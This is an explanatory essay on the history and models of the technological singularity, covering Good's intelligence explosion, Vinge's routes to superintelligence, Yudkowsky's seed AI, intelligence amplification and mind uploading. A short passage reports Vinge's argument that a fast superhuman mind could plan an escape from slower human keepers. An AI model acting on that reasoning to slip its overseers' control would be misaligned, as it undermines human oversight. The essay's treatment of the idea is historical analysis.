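# The technological singularity: individual and collective models of the intelligence explosion

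## What "technological singularity" means and where the term came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and earlier ways of predicting the future fail. The argument for it starts from the fact that people have done the inventing for nearly all of history, and human brains change very slowly. If people ever invent a better inventor than themselves, it can help produce a still better one, and with this feedback the pace of change will stop depending on human ability. The British statistician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, called the resulting break in history a singularity, and that became the common name.

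Writers who use the term disagree about what would become superhuman. Many have a single machine in mind, while others expect it to be a person working through a very close link to a computer. These are individual accounts, because one mind becomes superhuman. In collective accounts, it is a group, such as a network of people and computers that can do what no member could alone, or a whole society that keeps getting better at solving its problems. The two kinds of account are confused partly because the word's meaning changed from one writer to the next.

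### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work on game theory and computing. After he died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and changes in how people live, which together seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence was already in the draft that Ulam sent at the end of December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

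Later writers usually credit the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam says only that a conversation "centered on" the matter, not which of the two men put it in those terms. Just before it, Ulam describes a worry that was certainly von Neumann's, that humanity might one day lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things. The passage does not discuss thinking machines or superhuman minds.

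"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam and von Neumann both knew this sense, though one sentence cannot show that they meant it strictly. On the next page Ulam compares von Neumann's way of forecasting politics to "analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. A function cannot be extended this way through a singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but they give some support to reading the original phrase as a statement about the limits of forecasting.

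Ulam's sentence gives no cause beyond progress in general. Good (1959) gave a specific one in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM in December 1958, where he predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. The most quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Good argued that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", but he did not call this a singularity.

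Vinge connected the word "singularity" with the cause. According to a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and then wrote a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. The piece appeared in January 1983, though some web pages date it to 1993, probably confusing it with a later paper. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it under the 1983 date as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Danaylov's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (2012) reproduces a scan of the magazine page.

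Vinge opened the column by predicting that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared this transition in human history to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his evidence came from his own field, science fiction. He argued that writers could no longer honestly extrapolate to an interstellar future, and that to set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

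This moved the metaphor from mathematics to physics. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) explains that a black hole has a boundary, the event horizon, from behind which no light escapes, and a centre, the singularity, where the laws of science and the ability to predict break down. Vinge's comparison is with the centre, but people have since often used the word to mean a line past which nobody on this side can see, which fits the event horizon better.

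Vinge then built a novel on the idea, *Marooned in Realtime*, which the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry dates to 1986. In it, a few people return from devices that had held them outside time and find the Earth empty. They piece together the last records and learn that innovations that used to take years had come in months and then in days before the records stopped. One character calls this a Singularity rather than an extinction, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The character explains that people had learned to raise human intelligence itself, and that everything else followed from that. In *Omni*, about three years earlier, Vinge had attributed the Singularity to created minds. Brand notes that in a 1985 afterword Vinge predicted that the real event would come within his readers' lifetimes.

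Most later writers cite *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for the VISION-21 symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. In it, Vinge discussed his predecessors and said where he differed from them. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it could never properly absorb. He repeated the point in the 2001 interview. He and von Neumann agreed that the future would become unknowable, but Vinge thought the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than humans.

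Vinge's argument for expecting a sharp break starts from evolution. Animals adapt, but mostly no faster than natural selection can test each change on living bodies. Humans can simulate the results in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. Vinge himself called this an analogy, and most of the paper's argument depends on it.

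Vinge then listed four ways in which science might get there:

1. Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. Links between people and computers so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biological means of improving the natural human intellect.

He counted the variety as a reason for confidence, since any one of the four would be enough. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes added in 2003, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, still found that range reasonable. At the end of 2026, about four years of it remain.

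The dates depend on steady improvement in computer hardware, which the first three routes need directly and the fourth, according to the later notes, indirectly. How much hardware a mind requires was very uncertain. Vinge reported on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. A minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, and most expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than is generally believed, in which case the machines might be ten billion times too weak. Given this disagreement, the forecast's twenty-five-year range looks narrow.

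By 2003, Vinge had come to think that the strongest argument against a singularity was that people might have the raw computing power and still fail to organise it. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware it runs on. Under that law, each thousandfold improvement in hardware improves software by only the same fixed amount. In his 1998 replies to a group of commentators, Vinge had written that he would bet on the pessimistic law if engineers went on building large systems by deterministic methods, but that a turn to non-deterministic, "biological" methods would be a sign that the singularity was on its way. The neural networks behind present-day AI, which developers train instead of writing out rule by rule, look much more like the second kind of method.

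### Several claims under one name

Commentators in 1998 found it hard to say exactly what Vinge was predicting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished at least three claims: technical progress becomes extremely fast, so that its graph turns almost straight up (verticality); technology creates minds greater than human ones (superintelligence); and nobody can know much beforehand about what comes after (unpredictability). Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three, but could not tell which belonged to the definition of the singularity. If only the first two came true, one could say either that no singularity had occurred or that one had occurred and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

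Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, engineers might master nanotechnology (machines that can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule) while no superhuman mind exists. Bostrom expected very fast progress in that case, but no singularity, because people would still have to solve enormous design problems at human speed. Vinge agreed, and thought that overall progress would level off as the tools became too complex for their makers. That world might well count as a singularity under the wording of Ulam's memoir, at least for a while, because it has accelerating technology and a changed mode of life.

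In his replies, Vinge claimed only that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. From Bostrom's list, he kept superintelligence and a softened form of unpredictability but dropped verticality, which he now described as just a plausible side effect.

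He also denied, more than once, that anything becomes infinite. He wrote that the suggestion of infinity was "probably the greatest weakness" of the name, and he rather liked a rival label, "the transcendence", apart from its religious overtones. The SF Encyclopedia explains a mathematical singularity as a point where a graph veers off toward infinity, and many singularities are of that kind. In a talk at a futurist conference, Vinge (2005) used a broader sense, in which a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost and nothing need become infinite. For example, the graph of the absolute value of a number has a corner at zero, where it has no slope but its height is finite. Some authors do model growth that reaches infinity at a definite date, but that is a separate claim with its own mathematics, and Vinge's two points do not depend on it.

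Anders Sandberg, another writer on the future of technology, sorted the meanings differently. In a transcension, humans augment themselves or copy their minds into computers, and become something wholly different and unknowable. An inflexion point is the moment when progress along an S-shaped curve is fastest and begins to slow. A prediction horizon, or wall, is a date after which people today cannot predict or understand much of what happens. Vinge agreed that the prediction horizon was part of what he had meant by the word.

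The inflexion point differs from the other meanings because it marks the end of acceleration. Until that point, an S-shaped curve bends upward much as a runaway curve does, so decades of accelerating progress are poor evidence for choosing between the two. Sandberg objected to the transcension because the idea is so appealing that it tends to end discussion, as invoking the will of God does.

Unpredictability is the weakest part of the bundle, at least in its strong form. Bostrom pointed out that in this form it means people cannot know anything about life after the singularity, rather than that they happen to know little. Nobody would then have a reason to try to make the event go well, since no present action would have foreseeable results. He also thought the claim was false, because superhuman minds might still spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light, competing agents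 among them might still follow economic logic, and their makers would have some influence over what they valued. Unpredictability on its own is also too easy a test to meet. The SF Encyclopedia records the view that a singularity has already happened, because earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted the present world of networks and phones. Many past centuries would qualify by the same test.

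Vinge moved some way toward his critics on this point. In *Omni* in 1983, he wrote that the world would pass far beyond human understanding, and in a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". In 1998 he defended a "mild form" of the claim, that a superhuman world would be less knowable than earlier ones. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument for the strong version, although his intuition still favoured it. The mild form seems the better one to keep, because it still implies a break with the past and leaves room for the forecasts and warnings that Vinge went on making.

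The philosophical critique *Against the singularity hypothesis* adapts a more recent definition from a 2012 book. It defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that the growth of some quantity will accelerate, and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The definition is useful mainly because it leaves the quantity open. The quantity is technical progress in Ulam's sentence, the intelligence of machines for Good, and intelligence wherever it occurs for Vinge. Where to look for intelligence in Vinge's sense depends on two further questions.

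### Machines or people, one mind or many

One question is what technology amplifies, machines or people. The other is what the unit is, one mind or many. Either answer to the first can go with either answer to the second, which gives four possibilities:

| | One mind | Many minds |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Route 1, the "awake" computer; also Good's ultraintelligent machine | No separate route in 1993; in 2005 Vinge lists an internet that becomes intelligent by itself, and fine-grained distributed systems |
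| People | Route 3, intimate human-computer interfaces; route 4, biological improvement | Route 2, large networks together with their users |

In 1993, Vinge distinguished artificial intelligence from what he called Intelligence Amplification (IA), which means raising human ability with tools, interfaces and networks instead of building a separate mind. He counted every improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on as a small gain in IA. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. He also thought IA was very likely the easier route to superhuman intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in the human brain.

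IA is therefore distinct from the collective account, though the two often appear together. A lone user with a brain implant is a case of IA that fits the individual account. So is the human-computer chess team that Vinge wanted tournaments to admit, at least when it has only one human member. His proposal for office networks fits the collective account. He suggested that designers treat a working group and its software as a "combination organism" and write something like new rules of order for it, which would keep the group's attention on its task and separate each member's expertise from the member's ego.

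Route 2 could arguably go in either row. The 1993 text refers to networks "and their associated users", while the later reprint puts the users in parentheses, which could suggest that they are optional. Vinge's discussion of networks under IA supports the lower row, as does his description of the internet as a data processor whose millions of intelligent agents are "ourselves". A network that became superhumanly intelligent without users would belong in the upper row, and his 2005 list includes that possibility as a separate item.

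The line between the columns is harder to draw. Vinge expected a strongly superhuman intelligence, one better than humans in kind as well as in speed, to be a "society of mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many simpler agents. In 1998 Vinge imagined a being whose top-level, self-aware part was hardly deeper than a human, while the organisation beneath it was far more creative and competent than any person. Observers could disagree about whether that is a mind or an institution. In the 1993 paper, Vinge hinted that the bandwidth of a connection, the amount of information it carries per second, might separate self from others, but he did not give a threshold. By that criterion, parts that exchange information as freely as the regions of a brain do would count as one mind, while people who can only talk or write to each other would count as many.

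The word "superhuman" also poses a problem for collective accounts. Vinge remarked in 2005 that humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, and this seems right, since no single person could design and build an airliner. But if "superhuman" only means outperforming one person, groups have had superhuman intelligence for a very long time without causing a singularity. On a collective account, a singularity would therefore require something new, perhaps a group that outperforms every earlier group by a wide margin or improves faster than any of them did.

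### Hard and soft takeoff

A hard takeoff is a transition to superhuman intelligence that takes hours or days, and a soft takeoff is one that takes years or decades, though these figures have never been exact. In his 2003 notes, Vinge put a hard takeoff at a few hundred hours (about two weeks) and a soft one at decades or perhaps more than a century. In 2005, he shortened the hard takeoff to perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs, and the soft takeoff to years, with room for dispute about when it began and ended. Under both versions, a transition of six months would be neither hard nor soft.

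Good saw the issue before it had a name. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came close to some critical size. In that case, the world would go almost at once from having no machine of much use to having large numbers of excellent ones. He valued the more modest work of simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His premise has not held up well, since computers have been useful at every stage so far. That removes his reason for expecting a sudden jump, though one could still come later for other reasons.

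Vinge expected a fast transition, or hard takeoff, but hoped for a slow one, or soft takeoff, which would leave time for planning and careful experiment. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake. Either speed is possible in more than one cell of the table. His standard example of a hard takeoff is Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which the trigger is biological and doesn't involve computers. For soft takeoffs, he pointed to books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who both gave thinking machines a central place.

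## One mind that becomes superhuman: the self-improving machine and the augmented person

A single mind could become superhuman in two ways. Engineers could build a machine that improves itself, or technology could augment an existing person. Good made the classic case for the self-improving machine in 1965. Most later versions add detail to his argument, and many objections to it concern a premise he did not state.

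### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good gave talks on the subject before he published. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post about the paper, reproduces his note tracing it to lectures in October 1962 and January 1963. Much of the paper concerns the brain, and the argument for an explosion takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
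2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and each further step of improvement stays possible.
5. Repeated improvement would then produce an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good stated every step except the fourth. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument is conditional, so it does not depend on the date.

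The first three steps hold almost by definition, except that Good compares the machine with a single person, while computers are usually designed by large teams that build on decades of earlier work. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be worse at designing computers than the industry that made it. Good's phrase "far surpass" may cover this, since a large enough margin would make up for the size of a team. Many copies of the machine working together might also make up for it.

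The fourth step is much less secure. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability, the second adds five, the third two and a half, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, yet the total gain never reaches twenty points. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too fast, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee this.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later focused on this premise. Announcing his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013, he identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a mind can gain by using its present intelligence to develop faster computers or better algorithms. He added that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally, although several people had written formulas for sudden speedups in the economy. Yampolskiy (2015)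 approached the premise from computer science in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, analysing how the limits of computation restrict software that improves itself.

Some popular versions fill the gap with a trend in hardware. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by Damien Broderick, a human-level machine takes charge of its own development while its speed and storage double every eighteen months or faster, and it becomes superhuman very quickly by historical standards. But human engineers achieved the eighteen-month doubling, with factories and large budgets. Assuming that it continues or speeds up once a machine is in charge means assuming the fourth step again.

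According to the abstract of his paper, Good thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both to build the first machine. He offered a "subassembly theory" of how the brain physically holds memory and meaning. It modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons which fire together come to work as a unit, or cell assembly. On Good's view, the explosion could not begin until people had made this scientific advance unaided.

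### Yudkowsky's seed AI

In his early writing, Yudkowsky tried to remove that wait. In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page, *Staring Into The Singularity*, urging readers to reach the singularity as fast as possible. The page illustrated runaway growth with computers that double their own speed in ever shorter times, an example he later described as an introduction to feedback rather than a technical argument. By September 1998 he had a more detailed account.

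Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* grew out of an online debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, thirteen did so, and Vinge then replied. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Max More, doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything much better. While trying to answer him, Yudkowsky began listing every principle that would affect how an AI develops, and decided that the list needed its own page. When he announced the page, Yudkowsky (1998) credited More with stimulating it and said it was about half complete.

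LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI" and defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It might start with very little intelligence. In his comment for Hanson's debate, Yudkowsky wrote that the seed could be far less than human, just as an acorn is not a tree. Good's machine must surpass people at everything before the explosion starts, but a seed AI mainly needs to be good at understanding and rewriting programs.

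Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described the self-improvement loop with three quantities. Power is the computing hardware that the AI can use. Efficiency is how much intelligence its program gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on both, and it also raises efficiency, because a more intelligent program can optimise its own code better. In the short term power has a fixed maximum, even if that maximum is the whole internet, so at first the AI can improve only through efficiency.

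Whether self-improvement can continue without limit depends on how much further gain each improvement makes possible. Suppose that one added unit of intelligence lets the program improve its code enough to gain *r* more units, and that each of those units yields another *r*. The total gain is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. The total levels off at two units if *r* is 0.5 and at ten if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more and stays there, the total has no limit.

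Yudkowsky described this using the slope of efficiency plotted against intelligence. Where the slope is nearly flat, the AI has hit a "bottleneck". It passes the "Transcend Point" when each gain produces another that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. Later it may reach the "Singularity Point", where it is intelligent enough to improve its hardware too, and power also begins to rise. He left open whether growth after that would continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or stop at some level far above human intelligence.

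Yudkowsky expected progress to be uneven, because the return from self-improvement changes as the program changes. He guessed that the main bottleneck would be architecture, the overall organisation of the program. An AI must understand its own architecture to write entirely new abilities. Without that understanding, it can only make existing abilities run better. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to work in new domains. He suspected that architecture was the last bottleneck before takeoff, though he attached "no great force" to the claim.

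Yudkowsky also argued that "human-equivalent" AI is a misleading name, because a program with every human ability would combine them with what computers already do well. His example was a Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him at chess the year before. Such a player could wonder how to get a queen to some square, then pause for a fraction of a second while it automatically ran through a million moves. An AI could also have a "codic cortex", a part specialised for code as the human visual cortex is specialised for sight. Human programmers have no such part, and Yudkowsky compared their work to learning geometry without a visual cortex.

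From these points, he predicted a bottleneck followed by a sharp rise in the AI's ability. The rise would begin below the human level, pass it rapidly and end only when the AI could build its own advanced infrastructure, for example through nanotechnology. His estimates of the speed varied. In his comment for the debate, he wrote that the self-improvement itself could take a fraction of a second. In a mailing-list message later that month, he put the singularity between an hour and a year after a team produced an AI of transhuman scientific ability. These estimates may describe different stages, but he did not calculate either one.

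The strongest part of the argument for a fast snap concerns wasted hardware. Nobody knows in detail how the brain works, so the first seed AI might be a clumsy imitation that needs a hundred times the brain's computing power. If it then learned to program itself as efficiently as the brain, it could maintain its old level of intelligence on 1% of its hardware, and the rest would be free at once. Vinge had made a similar point in 1993. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He imagined the researchers being surprised, and protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

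The same reasoning allows for a slow transition too. If human programmers proved more efficient than evolution, a seed AI might reach human-level ability with a tenth of the brain's computing power and have none left for further growth. Yudkowsky accepted that it could then stay at that level for years, through two or three doublings of computer power, though he put the upper limit at ten years.

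Hanson asked what these estimates rested on, if not an analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) replied the next day, saying in effect that he had designed the system and was explaining how he thought it would work. In another passage, which Hanson quoted on 10 September 1998, he added that the history of AI looked to him like a few big wins in a wasteland of failures, so sharp jumps were the normal pattern. The reply is weak evidence for a particular speed, because the design was an unfinished document and nobody could test his predictions on a working program.

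The design is also outdated, because Yudkowsky advised using neural networks only as a last resort and developers now build nearly all leading AI systems from them. Most of such a system's ability lies in numbers it learned in training, and hardly any in code that people wrote. It would therefore learn far less about itself from reading its own source code than Yudkowsky's seed would have. This removes the quick, direct route he had in mind, but it does not rule out the loop in general, since an AI can also contribute to a successor by improving the training methods.

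### Amplifying a person

The idea of raising a person's intelligence with machines is older than Good's paper. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), proposed an "intelligence-amplifier". Ashby held that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting a good answer from a great many possible ones. He thought a person could specify what counts as a good answer and leave a machine to generate and test candidates. This would greatly amplify the person's own selection, just as a crane's engine amplifies the driver's small effort in moving a lever.

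J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much early research on interactive computing, proposed a more equal partnership. In his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by searching for information, calculating or plotting graphs. He expected the partnership to end eventually, since machines might one day do most thinking alone. But he wrote that it could last ten years or five hundred, and that those years would be the most creative in intellectual history.

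Vinge gave this tradition a more ambitious goal, superhuman intelligence, and thought IA was the easier road to it because evolution had already produced the hardest parts. To build an AI, he argued, people would first have to understand what they really are and then reproduce all of it in a machine, whereas IA builds on what already works. He offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms benefit from living together, is a great driving force in evolution.

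Yudkowsky (1998) drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts about the brain. In a message headed *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he wrote that the first people with enhanced brains would go on to build AIs, because designing a mind from scratch takes less work than untangling one that evolved. An evolved brain comes with no documentation, and nothing in evolution keeps its parts separate enough for an engineer to change one without disturbing the rest. His correspondent, Joe Jenkins, asked why anyone would have to untangle the natural mind completely. This is a good question, because the projects on Vinge's list differ greatly in how much knowledge of the brain they require.

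Several of Vinge's proposals require almost nothing. One was a human-computer team for "hill-climbing" problems, in which a program seeks the best solution through a series of small improvements. The search is hard to picture when a problem has many dimensions, so Vinge suggested displays and controls that would let a person's intuition guide it. He wanted decision-support software to be more symmetrical, with the user guiding the program as well as receiving information from it. He also proposed that artists and computers combine their strengths more fully, and cited the computer artist Karl Sims as someone already doing this.

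Vinge's case for human-computer chess teams was mainly about incentives. In 1993, programs could already beat almost every human player, but few people had asked how a human could use a program to play better than either could alone. Tournaments that admitted computers had given chess programmers a goal, and Vinge hoped that tournaments for teams would do the same for IA. Players later took up the idea, and their results bear on whether combined minds outperform single ones.

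Another project was an interface that would give people access to computers and networks without tying them to a desk. Vinge noted that commercial interest was already driving this work, and smartphones have since given billions of people that access. By his broad definition, that is a very large gain in IA. Yet it has not made any individual user superhuman in the sense that matters for a singularity, which suggests that better access to information is not enough unless the mind also changes how it uses that information.

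Vinge's list also includes direct brain links, which are more ambitious. He thought they were feasible at low data rates, because people learn flexibly and the electrodes might not need to reach precisely chosen neurons. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who would otherwise have to pick words from menus. At eight bits per letter, that is about twelve letters a second, roughly the pace of speech. A connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes.

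Even then, such a link would only take over a path that the brain already has. Adding a new high-bandwidth path would be much harder. Vinge wrote that just sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it", because the brain would have no structures ready to use the signals. He suggested having the grid in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. He expected no success in the first years, but thought animals that grew up with access to complex simulated neural structures might eventually develop additional senses and interesting intellectual abilities.

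IA is easier than AI as long as it leaves the brain alone, and Yudkowsky's objection has little force against projects such as a chess team or a better display. But the projects most likely to produce a superhuman person change the brain itself, and there its tangled, evolved design is a real obstacle. Vinge's general claim is therefore more plausible for the projects that matter less to the singularity.

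Changing the brain biologically faces a related obstacle. The other page Yudkowsky announced in 1996 proposed "Algernon's Law", that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a small genetic change made people more intelligent without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have spread it already. The law still allows enhancements whose drawbacks were serious during human evolution but matter little now. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky thought that devoting more neurons to a particular mental ability would improve it considerably. He believed that evolution had not done this because the benefit did not justify the extra energy the neurons would need, in an organ that already uses about 20% of the body's energy. People with plenty of food could supply that energy. His evidence was partly personal, and he admitted that the claim would be hard to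 prove without further experiments.

Vinge became less sure that IA would come first. In the 1998 debate, he called betting on the scenarios foolish, but he ranked them and put IA in a tie for third place. A very hard takeoff from networks of many small computing devices came first, and a failure to manage software complexity, with no singularity at all, came second. He thought IA might develop slowly and then become explosive, and that it could surprise the public because it might emerge from research that did not seem relevant. In a later interview, 3:AM's *Time Will Tell*, he expected all the routes to mix, and thought those involving people gave some reason to believe humans could influence the result.

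### Replacing the brain and merging with machines

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a more radical way for a person to become superhuman. In *Mind Children* (1988), a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that reproduces its behaviour. The patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and the simulation. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes that layer and moves on to the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer, which can be connected to a new body.

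Moravec also described a gentler version. A computer taps into the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and learns over many years from the signals passing between them. It gradually begins to add its own. As the brain ages and fails, the computer takes over more of its functions, until the person's mind is entirely in the machine.

Moravec made the procedure gradual to persuade readers that the patient survives. He thought that a person is a pattern and a process, so the material carrying the pattern does not matter. Others would say that the patient dies and a copy wakes up. This dispute makes little difference to the singularity, because the resulting mind would have the same abilities either way.

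More importantly, the procedure requires little theory. A surgeon who can reproduce the behaviour of each small piece of tissue does not need to know how the pieces produce thought. In principle, this avoids both Good's requirement that designers understand the mind and Yudkowsky's problem of untangling it. In 1998 Vinge valued the idea because it sidesteps most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. However, the procedure needs extremely detailed scanning and a great deal of computing power. Moravec estimated that about ten trillion operations per second would match a brain, but he scaled that number up from how well computers could do the work of the retina. An accurate simulation of every neuron could require far more.

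Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, expected people and machines to merge through many smaller steps. His book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) was mostly about AI itself, but the merger was central to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In the later book, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain's computing capacity around 2020, that people would have high-bandwidth neural implants by 2029, and that humans and computers would no longer be clearly distinct by 2099.

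The growth in this account comes from a long-running trend. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil argued that every evolutionary process, including technology, grows exponentially, and that even the rate of growth increases. This does not require the person or the machine to rewrite itself. Kurzweil's account therefore does not depend on Good's fourth step in the same form, but it does depend on the trend holding for decades.

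If the merger continued long enough, the machine part of the mind would come to do almost all the thinking, because it keeps growing and the biological part does not. The augmented person would then differ from an AI mainly in history and values. Those differences could still matter a great deal to the person, but the two individual accounts may lead to much the same kind of mind.

### Faster minds and better minds

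These routes would not all produce the same kind of superhuman mind. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-level mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind. He introduced the weak form to explain why he thought people could not keep a superintelligence confined. A person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would have almost two years to plan an escape in what the masters experience as one minute.

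Speed also has limits. Vinge thought that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which the mind would experience as tens of thousands of years. This is likely because, as he wrote elsewhere in the paper, a mind that stays at the same capacity for a few thousand years would come to look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

To show what strong superhumanity adds, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would presumably still not understand arithmetic. Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence describe only a faster human, and he thought the strong form was the better guide to life after the singularity.

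| Individual route | Faster than a human? | Better in kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving machine | Yes, on fast enough hardware | Yes, if it can give itself new abilities |
| Person with a workstation | On the tasks that the computer does | Probably not, since the person's own mind stays the same |
| High-bandwidth brain link | For the work that passes to the machine | Possibly, if the brain learns to use the added structures |
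| Biological improvement | Only slightly, since neurons stay slow | Possibly, through larger or differently organised brains |
| Moravec's copied brain | Yes, as soon as faster hardware is available | Only after someone improves the copy |

Vinge wrote in 1998 that copying minds into computers, in its most conservative form, gives only weak superhumanity, because the people involved would not themselves become much greater. Even if they were immortal, they would have the limits of their original blueprint, but outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity.

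The dog example shows that speed alone would not raise a dog's mind to the human level, but it does not show that there is another level above humans. Damien Sullivan, who also commented in 1998, argued that people can abstract beyond what is built into their brains and can in principle follow any procedure that a computer can. On this view, humans differ in kind from dogs, but a superintelligence would differ from a human only in memory and speed.

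Sullivan's argument is good against the idea that a superhuman mind could think thoughts no human could ever understand, but weaker against strong superhumanity itself. Someone who could, given enough years, follow every line of a proof might never have found it, and an intelligence explosion requires the ability to find new ideas. Sullivan also accepted that some ideas might have too many parts for human memory to hold.

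### Would faster thinkers have better ideas?

Max More, whose doubts had prompted Yudkowsky to write, accepted that people would create human-level AI and that speeding it up would probably make weak superhumanity easy to reach. He did not think strong superhumanity would follow automatically. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, have not managed to make themselves much smarter, and he saw no reason why AIs of the same level should do better.

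The prospect of faster minds did not change his view, because a community of people can match a fast thinker by dividing up the work. Superfast minds would still have limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and have to wait for the results of their experiments. Millions of them working together might make impressively fast progress. But without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, he wrote, faster thinking "will not make a major difference". He expected great improvements in intelligence to take years, decades or even centuries.

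More's comparison with a community holds only for work that people can divide. A thousand mathematicians can check a thousand separate cases at once, but they cannot begin the last step of a proof before someone has found the steps that lead to it. On such problems, one mind that thinks a thousand times faster has an advantage that no number of ordinary minds can match. The point about experiments is harder to answer, at least for experiments that involve more than running a program.

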